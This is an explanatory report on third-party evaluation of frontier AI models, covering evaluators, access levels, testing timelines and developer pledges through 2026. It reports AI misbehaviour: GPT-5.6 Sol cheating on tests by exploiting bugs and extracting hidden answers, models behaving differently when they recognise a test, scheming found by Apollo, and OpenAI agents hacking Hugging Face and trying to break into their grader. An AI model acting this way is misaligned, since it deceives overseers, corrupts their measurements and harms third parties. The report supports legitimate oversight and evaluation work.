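# Third-party evaluation of frontier AI models: why developers adopted it and whether they were slow

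## What third-party evaluation is and who does it

Third-party evaluation of artificial intelligence means that organisations outside an AI company test its models and check its claims about their safety. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A small group of developers makes these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. An outside group might measure how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or look for signs that it deceives its users. Much of the testing takes place in the days or weeks before a developer releases a model.

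Third-party evaluation of frontier models is only a few years old. The list of model evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* starts in March 2023, with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests how well models work on their own. Developers take part voluntarily, since no law requires them to, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Supporters of outside evaluation disagree about whether developers adopted it too late, how much the tests find, how much access to a company evaluators need, and whether evaluators that depend on a developer for access can judge it freely.

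The terms used in this field are not settled. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "evaluation" for any measurement or analysis of a model or of the organisation that runs it, "verification" for confirming that a particular claim is true, and "assessment" for either or both. Their "frontier AI audit" combines evaluation and verification and requires deep, secure access to information that the company does not publish. In their view, auditing in that full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025, though they count a METR review of an Anthropic risk assessment among the first examples of the lowest level of audit.

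### What an outsider can check

An outsider can examine a model's capabilities, its behaviour, its safeguards, or the company behind it, and a good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. For example, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies how AI could aid the misuse of biology, also tested it.

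Capability is what a model can do when a skilled person tries to get the most out of it. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored 68% on World-Class Bio, a set of niche biology questions that only a handful of specialists can answer. That was about nine percentage points above OpenAI's previous flagship, and the model beat every human expert on each of SecureBio's four knowledge tests. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the number of hours a skilled person would need for a software task that the model completes half the time.

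A model's behaviour, or propensity, is what it tends to do when it has several options. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same set-up. It exploited bugs in the test environment, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Cheating also makes capability harder to measure. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and it trusted neither figure. Good behaviour can also mislead, because a model that recognises a test may act differently during it. METR (2026) raised this doubt about Anthropic's own assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

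Safeguards are meant to keep users from a model's dangerous capabilities. Some are trained into the model so that it refuses certain requests, and others are filters that block a question or an answer. SecureBio asked GPT-5.6 Sol to design genetic sequences that evade the screening tools of companies that sell synthetic DNA. A version without safeguards found a method that evaded one commercial tool on the large majority of attempts, though the method would be awkward for a malicious actor to use. The version meant for launch refused the task. After the model's limited release, SecureBio tested it on a separate set of questions. It refused 66% of the high-risk ones, compared with over 90% for the best models, and answered 99% of the harmless ones.

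Evaluators can also examine whether a company follows its own safety process and whether its evidence supports its conclusions. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument using unpublished Anthropic material and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Such checks remain uncommon. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside work focuses on what models can do, with much less on how companies govern risk.

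### Who does the testing

Developers test their own models first. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes two stages of internal work, one on capabilities and one on safeguards, and says outside assessment supplements both. Internal teams have full access to the model, but companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, said in a keynote summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

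A developer can also hire outsiders to help with its own assessment. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives two examples, and in both OpenAI framed the question and drew the conclusion. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited specialists to try their own biology scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request however harmful, and to score how much help it gave. OpenAI used the scores in its own judgement of the risk. Before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI ran experiments in which it retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible, and asked outside reviewers to criticise the method. OpenAI changed the procedure in response to their comments, but it chose which recommendations to accept.

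SecureBio undertakes to control its own conclusions by choosing its methods, controlling the analysis and wording of its public reports, and publishing them separately from the developer's. Developers may review a report before publication and flag confidential business information, but they may not remove a result because it is unfavourable. These commitments build on AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. Whether an organisation is paid does not reliably show which role it plays. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, while METR accepts no compensation and has both run its own evaluations and reviewed OpenAI's method for gpt-oss.

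A small number of organisations do most of the work:

- METR measures how long and complex a task a model can finish alone, and how far models can speed up AI research. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, as METR lists on its site.
- Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues aims that it hides from the people in charge of it.
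- SecureBio tests biological knowledge and laboratory skills, and how well models refuse dangerous requests about them.
- Irregular tests skill at breaking into computer systems. It assessed GPT-5 for OpenAI, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* names it as Anthropic's partner for cybersecurity evaluations.
- Redwood Research, a non-profit, studies how people might lose control of AI systems.
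- Transluce, a research non-profit, builds tools for examining how models behave. Its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum.
- Faculty, a British AI company, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, which agreed in September 2026 to place evaluators inside Anthropic.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models before and after release.
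- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, does similar work for the American government.

The two government institutes have tested the same models as the private groups. OpenAI said in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that it had given both institutes early versions of its o3 model, the American one to test cyber and biological capabilities and the British one to test a range that included cyber and chemical capabilities. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a ten-member group founded in November 2024 that now also writes guidance for private evaluators. A government can also have a company run the tests. Under an agreement with the American institute, Scale AI offered developers tests that the two had designed together, and each developer could choose whether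 to share its results with the government.

### How much an evaluator gets to see

What an evaluator can find depends on what the developer lets it see. The table runs from the least access to the most.

| Access | What the evaluator receives | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | The same service as any customer | Tests of the released model, though safeguards may hide its full ability |
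| An early version | A copy to question before release | Warnings while the developer can still act on them |
| A version with safeguards off | A copy with filters disabled, or one that never refuses | Telling a model that cannot do a task from one that will not |
| Checkpoints and training records | Saved copies from several stages of training, and details of the training data | Comparing versions, and anticipating what the model may have learned |
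| Internal documents and staff | Full internal test results, incident records, interviews | Checking the company's claims as well as its model |

Developers do not always grant these in order. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final version, a version without safeguards, and the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. OpenAI also supplied updated answers to a METR questionnaire on risk. METR's list of what it received includes no training records.

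Researchers often classify access more technically. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator sends in questions and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds partial views of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to those workings and lets it retrain the model on its own terms. Brundage and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access to training data, source code, logs and company documents. Charnock and colleagues count the chain of thought and helpful-only versions as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues put the chain of thought under grey-box access and helpful-only versions outside the box. So when a developer says it gave "black-box access",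 the evaluator may or may not have been able to read the model's reasoning.

According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators in January 2026 had only the access of an ordinary user. Even the deepest access they knew of was limited to testing through an API (an interface that lets one program call another), some unpublished documents, the model's chain of thought, helpful-only versions of the model, written assurances from the company and a single staff interview. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer for weeks or months, are meant to see considerably more.

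Short timelines limit evaluators as much as shallow access does. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the minimum for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones, and rely on tools they already have. SecureBio (2026) had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April.

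Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator who can see word probabilities may work out a model's size and design, and a leaked method for removing safeguards would help criminals. Charnock and colleagues think developers can contain most of these risks with non-disclosure agreements, supervised reading rooms and interfaces that keep the model on the developer's own servers. Other industries already use such measures with their auditors.

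### A pre-release test from agreement to publication

The developer starts the process by deciding which evaluators to approach, for which model, and how long before release. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice. Before testing begins, the two sides sign a non-disclosure agreement that limits what the evaluator can publish, and sometimes agree on payment. Under contract extracts that OpenAI has published, anything an evaluator creates or discovers with an unreleased model is OpenAI's confidential information.

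Developers also have almost complete control over evaluators' access to their models. OpenAI chose which checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol to share and switched off the model's biological filters for SecureBio's tests. SecureBio had several checkpoints and reported results for the one that OpenAI described as representative of the launch version. An evaluator with this kind of access has to take the developer's word that the checkpoint it tested matches the product, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change considerably in the weeks before release.

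The evaluator has most say during the testing itself. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated a model like a chatbot and just asked it questions. Evaluators now often run it inside a harness, software that lets the model use tools and work through a long task. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its own harness, Codex, and offered SecureBio suggestions for drawing out the model's best performance, but SecureBio kept control of the method. The developer still runs the servers, and Brundage and colleagues list the problems that result: strict limits on the number of requests, faults that appear only after hours of testing, and mid-test model updates that invalidate earlier results.

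Evaluators give the developer feedback before the public sees anything. METR, for instance, shared an interim report with OpenAI before publishing one of its evaluations. Developers can also share information with evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that, for an earlier model, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. The developer then decides whether to fix a problem, delay the model or release it. OpenAI describes outside results as additional evidence for that decision, and the arrangement gives the evaluator no veto.

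Results are usually published in two ways. The developer summarises the outside tests in its system card, the document that accompanies a new model, and chooses how much to include. Brundage and colleagues observe that Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers there without naming them. The evaluator may also publish its own report, subject to its agreement with the developer. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol and its earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Lucas Sato of METR listed some of what such a review had removed from one report, including longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said the cuts did not change the report's conclusions or tone.

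METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking for confidential material and would not interfere with judgements about risk. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on unpublished information, and told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". After a model's release, METR may freely publish any part of its work that relied only on information that has since become public.

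## What developers promised and what they did, 2022 to August 2026

A few developers have let outsiders test their models since 2022 and have made public promises about such testing since 2023. The promises rarely specified how much time evaluators would have or how much they would see. The table compares the main promises with what developers did.

| Date | Who | Promise or proposal | What followed | Time evaluators had |
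|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Anthropic | Asked the US government to require outside testing before release; said it was building a tool so that its outside auditor could retrain its models | METR's next report on a Claude model came in October 2024 | Not published |
| July 2023 | Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta | Testing before release, partly by independent experts | OpenAI and Anthropic named outside evaluators for many models, Google for few | From three working days to about ten weeks |
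| February 2024 | OpenAI | Outside testers to start as early as is reasonable | More than 100 people tested GPT-4o | About ten weeks before launch |
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Access for the US institute to major new models before and after release | The institute tested models from both companies | One week each for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 |
| By February 2025 | More than 16 developers | To follow written safety plans | OpenAI revised its plan in April 2025 and kept the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a risky model | No time set |
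| February 2026 | Anthropic | To seek outside evaluators for its safety arguments | METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report | Not published |

### The first tests

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before it released the model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, takes this date from the GPT-4 system card. In November 2022, Anthropic started working with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluations team later became METR. According to Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment*, ARC wanted to know whether the company's model could "survive and spread", or copy itself and acquire resources without human help.

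ARC also tested several early versions of GPT-4 as part of OpenAI's red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. ARC could not fine-tune them (train them further on a particular task) and did not have the final version, which could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning to reliably judge the released model's risky capabilities, but it released GPT-4 without those tests.

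Anthropic and METR later described this early work differently. In June 2023 Anthropic called ARC its "independent auditing partner". In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked readers not to think of it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude, and called the tests informal pilots. METR had worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to report its findings to anyone outside the two companies. There was also no formal expectation that the findings would affect release decisions.

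Anthropic's remark about ARC came in a submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that had asked how to hold AI companies to account. Anthropic wanted the government to "empower third party auditors" and, once there were enough good testers, to require outside red teaming before an advanced system could be released. It recommended audits during training, directly after training and before release. It also suggested a new review for any training run above 10^26 calculations until better measures of capability were available.

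In the submission, Anthropic argued that auditors could not properly test a highly capable model with the access an ordinary customer gets. It said they needed to fine-tune the model themselves, both to find everything it could do and to see how it would behave after a criminal had retrained it. Anthropic said it was building a tool that would let ARC do this without handling the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The public record does not show whether ARC ever used the tool. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists no evaluations of a Claude model between March 2023 and October 2024.

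Anthropic also proposed exchange programmes that would place auditors inside companies for a time, and company staff inside auditing bodies. It agreed to host embedded evaluators in September 2026, more than three years later.

### The White House commitments

The Biden White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (July 2023) records the agreement of seven companies to have both their own staff and independent experts test the security of their systems before release. Some of the commitments also called for third-party oversight, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023).

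The think tank CNAS (2023) noted that an accompanying document limited the commitments to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, this excluded models from a company that caught up with the leader but did not overtake it.

OpenAI then made its outside testing more formal. In 2023 it invited applications to a Red Teaming Network, seeking people with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. It told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) that it brought in red teamers as early in a model's development as was reasonable, so that their findings could inform its decisions.

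GPT-4o is the best-documented case. According to OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, had snapshots of the model for "several months before deployment". The dates in the GPT-4o system card imply a shorter period. Testing ran from early March to late June 2024 and OpenAI launched the model on 13 May, so about ten weeks of testing came before the launch and about six weeks after. METR published its report on GPT-4o on 7 August, almost three months after the launch.

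Google disclosed less. It reported that outside groups had tested a February 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks", with black-box access.

### Access for government institutes

The US government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and later set it up within NIST. In the summer of 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the institute would have early access to the company's next model, as Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* reported.

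OpenAI and Anthropic both signed agreements with the institute that August. The agreements provided for access to major new models before and after public release, according to ANSI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). NIST said the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. NIST did not publish the agreements, and a spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities," according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). Without the texts, outsiders cannot tell how early the companies had to grant access or whether they have kept to the terms.

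The American institute published its first evaluation in November 2024. It had tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with the British institute before release, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The two institutes measured the model's biological, cyber and software skills and tried to get past its safeguards. The British institute had already worked with Anthropic before the release of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

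Evaluators with early access did not always fully test a product before its release. In July 2025 OpenAI worked with CAISI, the American institute under its new name, on ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user. According to OpenAI, CAISI used its early access to learn how the system was built and attacked the product after its release.

Under an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, companies that take part give federal agencies up to 30 days to evaluate the cyber capabilities of their top models before a wider release, as Quartz (2026) reported. A classified test of cyber skills determines which models qualify. Agencies could get less than 30 days, but the maximum is much longer than the one-week windows that CAISI had for Anthropic's models.

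### How long evaluators had with each model

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. Its eight sources said that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to assess its models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relayed that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one called the change "reckless". OpenAI's head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

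METR raised the same problem that month in its report on o3 and o4-mini. It said it had done the evaluation "in a relatively short time" with only simple software around the model, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores (TechCrunch, *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*). METR added that testing a model's capabilities before release was not enough on its own to manage the risk.

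The next table gives the published times, mostly from miclchen's collection. An AI model did much of the research for that collection and its author spot-checked the results, but most entries quote the developer or evaluator directly. The table leaves out the many models for which nobody published a time.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Outside experts, including ARC | Recruitment from August 2022; length of access not published |
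| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Unnamed groups | "A number of weeks" |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | More than 100 red teamers | About ten weeks |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days (12 for the smaller o1-mini) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days by OpenAI's account, three weeks by METR's |
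| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; one week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures do not show a steady fall in testing time. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew in the months around the Financial Times report, from a week for GPT-4.5 to three weeks for GPT-5, then dropped back to two. The British institute's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days for Claude Opus 4.5 to three working days for Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison with GPT-4 is also weaker than it looks, because OpenAI never published how long each outside expert had that model, and a large group of people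 probing a chatbot does different work from a specialist team that runs a model through long tasks.

Still, since September 2024 no evaluator in the table has spent 20 business days on a model. AEF-1, in line with the European code, says a substantially new system often needs at least that long. METR came closest with GPT-5. OpenAI gave it a first version on 10 July 2025, four weeks before release, and METR worked on the model for three of those weeks.

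METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the final model's release. It had access to o1-preview for six days and said it could not confidently set an upper limit on what that model could do.

Anthropic gave UK AISI an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before launch, and acknowledged that this was "fairly short notice". It sent Apollo Research one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, then launched the model on 5 February. Apollo expected to need significant time to develop the experiments it wanted, and declined to give a formal assessment.

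### Outside review of developers' own safety claims

By the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, more than 16 developers had committed to follow written safety plans for judging and controlling the risks of their own models, according to Anthropic. Anthropic had published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In Paris it asked governments to enforce openness about the plans and to help measure the risks, including through third-party evaluators.

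Safety plans leave most of the judgement to the company. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group makes recommendations and management decides. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it reserved the option to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as the overall level of risk did not rise.

Later in 2025 outsiders began to check more of the reasoning behind such decisions. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" for METR's evaluation of GPT-5, and METR reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told METR that it had not put direct pressure on the model in training to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it was not relying on the model for critical safety work inside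 the company. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. It left most of the risk that a model might sabotage its own developer out of that evaluation, partly because assessing this risk convincingly might require much closer collaboration with OpenAI.

Anthropic allowed outside review of its reports on that risk. According to its own list, METR published reviews of a pilot report in October 2025 and of a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, five weeks after Anthropic released the model. Also in March, METR published the results of an attempt to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. In May, METR published its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

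Anthropic introduced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under this version, it publishes more about the risks of its models and looks for outside evaluators to assess its safety arguments and comment on them publicly. The policy gives outside reviewers no power to stop a release. It also gives Anthropic more freedom than earlier versions did to decide how serious a risk is and how to respond, which critics of the company objected to.

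METR's work with developers now includes investigating accidents. On 26 August 2026 it published a short investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI cooperated.

### Which developers did most and least

Judging by what developers and evaluators have published, OpenAI and Anthropic have taken part in the most third-party evaluation. METR lists 11 model evaluations it carried out with developers between March 2023 and August 2026. Nine covered a model from OpenAI and four covered a model from Anthropic, including two that covered both. None covered a model from Google, Meta or xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic were also the two companies that signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024.

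OpenAI has a longer record of model tests than Anthropic, and since 2025 it has usually given METR more time than Anthropic gave the British institute. Anthropic has gone further in letting outsiders criticise its risk assessments. After April 2025, METR published no evaluation of a new Claude model until September 2026, and most of the work it published with Anthropic in that period covered the company's reports and internal monitoring.

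Google comes some way behind. Mostly unnamed groups have tested its models, and it took part in METR's pilot risk assessments, as did Meta. Meta and xAI have the thinnest records of the five. Neither appears in miclchen's collection of testing times, although xAI has given METR access to its models and free use of them for research. Either company may have arranged undisclosed tests.

In 2025, METR tested models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Qwen, three times without the companies' involvement.

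## Why developers say they brought evaluators in

Outside testing is voluntary, takes a developer's time and puts its secrets at risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their explanation of why they accept it. Until about 2025 they mostly said that outsiders had expertise they lacked. In 2026 they talked more about showing the public that their safety claims were true. Critics think that accidents, investigations and planned stock-market listings forced them to act.

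### The developers' reasons

In February 2024 OpenAI told NIST that any single organisation would struggle to hire leading experts in every subject that matters to AI safety. Its example was a study of whether GPT-4 helped people find information for creating a biological threat. Outside biosecurity experts helped design the tasks, and OpenAI said that involving subject experts in the grading made the study more objective. Participants who had GPT-4 as well as ordinary sources such as the internet had at most a mild advantage over those with only the ordinary sources. OpenAI's later work with Apollo Research followed the same reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the two organisations built tests for scheming together and found signs of it in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

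A company that only needs expertise can hire specialists and keep their findings private. Letting them publish makes sense only if the company also wants other people to believe the findings. Developers mentioned this motive as early as July 2023, when companies agreed in the White House commitments that red teaming was essential for both successful products and public confidence, according to OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and OpenAI said this supported "accountable and transparent evaluation". By November 2026 Sam Altman was saying that an outside opinion on safety work would be "increasingly important and valuable", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

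Anthropic gives a more specific reason in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but it cannot publish all the evidence behind them. Some of that evidence would help criminals, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. It hopes this will narrow the gap between what it and outsiders know about its systems.

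This only works if readers trust the evaluator. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how a test can mislead. For example, a model may pretend during training to share its developer's aims. Anthropic also says evaluators need to be independent of the company and should hold no shares in it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that they need access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish.

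METR's November 2026 report on how quickly Anthropic's research is speeding up shows the value and limits of this arrangement. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models and let it interview researchers, so METR could study something that outsiders could not measure. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had then redacted a lot, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. Readers cannot see the redacted evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement on those points.

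### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave evaluators a larger role. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, but he did not propose halting training.

Two things had convinced Amodei. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which he thought could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face attack in July, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that graded them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

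He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of embedded evaluators continuing, employee-level access. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some forms of agreement would need government support for legal reasons.
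3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei said the steps need not happen strictly in this order, but he called the evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. A developer that makes such a promise has a strong incentive to break it, and its rivals cannot check from outside. He wrote that evaluators could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also expected companies to set voluntary standards more successfully with evaluators already in place, since laws take time to pass.

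Evaluators also had their own reasons for wanting to work inside companies. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research said that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do harm while deployed internally, long before any pre-release test, and the danger would depend partly on how well the company monitored it.

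Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers. Anthropic did not commit to slowing down on its own.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei cited banking as a precedent, because regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Anthropic expanded on the comparison in October, arguing that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, so regulators put examiners inside it to spot dangerous risk-taking before it harms the public. Clubic reported that Anthropic acknowledged the parallel was imperfect.

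Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, thinks the comparison fits. His column *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»*, published in Arabic, describes how three American agencies, including the Federal Reserve, place teams inside the banks they supervise. The teams meet staff and managers, read internal documents and follow daily operations. They can force a bank to correct any weakness they find.

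Anthropic has announced no such power for its evaluators, and it chose them, whereas a bank cannot choose its regulator. Hughes wants a public agency to do the work for AI, though he notes that bank supervisors have sometimes identified a danger without acting on it, or given way to pressure from the banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, while Anthropic had admitted six METR staff, who could not audit a frontier developer on their own (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). The banking example is a good argument for putting evaluators inside a company, but being inside does not give them a regulator's authority.

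### What OpenAI wants assessors to do

Altman agreed with Amodei on the day the essay appeared and promised evaluators similar access to OpenAI. Ten days later OpenAI published a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. OpenAI wanted assessors to be able to challenge its assumptions, find risks it had missed and reach their own conclusions about its safeguards, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

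Ahmad defined a safety claim as a specific statement about a model that evidence can test, such as a claim that a safeguard blocks a certain kind of attack. It should include the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. Ahmad defined a safety case as an argument, built from several claims, that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. The company must state the remaining uncertainty and risk.

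The document covers four areas of work. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* summarises all of them:

- **Safety cases.** Assessors check whether the evidence supports OpenAI's argument and whether staff kept to the conditions in it. They also look for training methods that reward deception or cheating. This work covers training, evaluation, internal deployment and public release.
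- **Safeguards.** With grey-box access, assessors try to get past the safeguards and check whether they stop a model from adding to a user's cyber or biological abilities. OpenAI also wants them to test, under realistic conditions, how agents interact with access controls and with sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them.
- **Capabilities.** Assessors measure what models can do in chemistry, biology, cybersecurity and the improvement of AI itself.
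- **Incidents.** Assessors investigate serious cases in which a model acted against its developer's intentions.

OpenAI expected several assessments to run at once, some for weeks or months. Under its seven principles, the developer and assessors agree on clearly defined questions beforehand, and assessors use transparent standards and methods. Assessors should be competent and independent. Their access should be proportionate and respect legal, security and intellectual-property limits. Publication should protect confidential information, so the developer gets time to fix a problem first and may request redactions.

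The principle of proportionate access already suggested narrower access than Altman had promised. An employee can follow up on a suspicion by asking a colleague or opening another file, while an assessor whose access depends on an agreed question may have to ask permission first.

### The pressures of 2026

Critics attribute the pledges to what was happening to the companies at the time. ChinaTalk's podcast discussion *ModelTalk* describes how existing public anger about data centres combined with the Hugging Face attack, the letter *Pacing the Frontier* from industry staff, and a public warning by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic. Amodei's essay used the same phrase as the letter's title. The table lists these events alongside the companies' steps towards outside evaluation.

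| Date (2026) | Pressure on developers | Steps towards outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Before July | | METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports and attacks its internal monitoring |
| July | OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face; staff letter on pacing | METR and Redwood Research each place a researcher inside OpenAI from 21 July |
| August | Detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack | The pilot inside OpenAI ends on 11 August |
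| Early September | Coxon resigns from Anthropic | |
| 12 September | | Amodei and Altman promise employee-level access |
| 18 September | | Anthropic announces its partnership with Accenture |
| 22 September | | OpenAI publishes its areas and principles |
| 29–30 September | White House accord; confirmation of a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) probe | |
| 15 October | | Anthropic announces that six METR staff have access |
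| 16 November | California sues OpenAI the same week | OpenAI announces agreements with four assessors |

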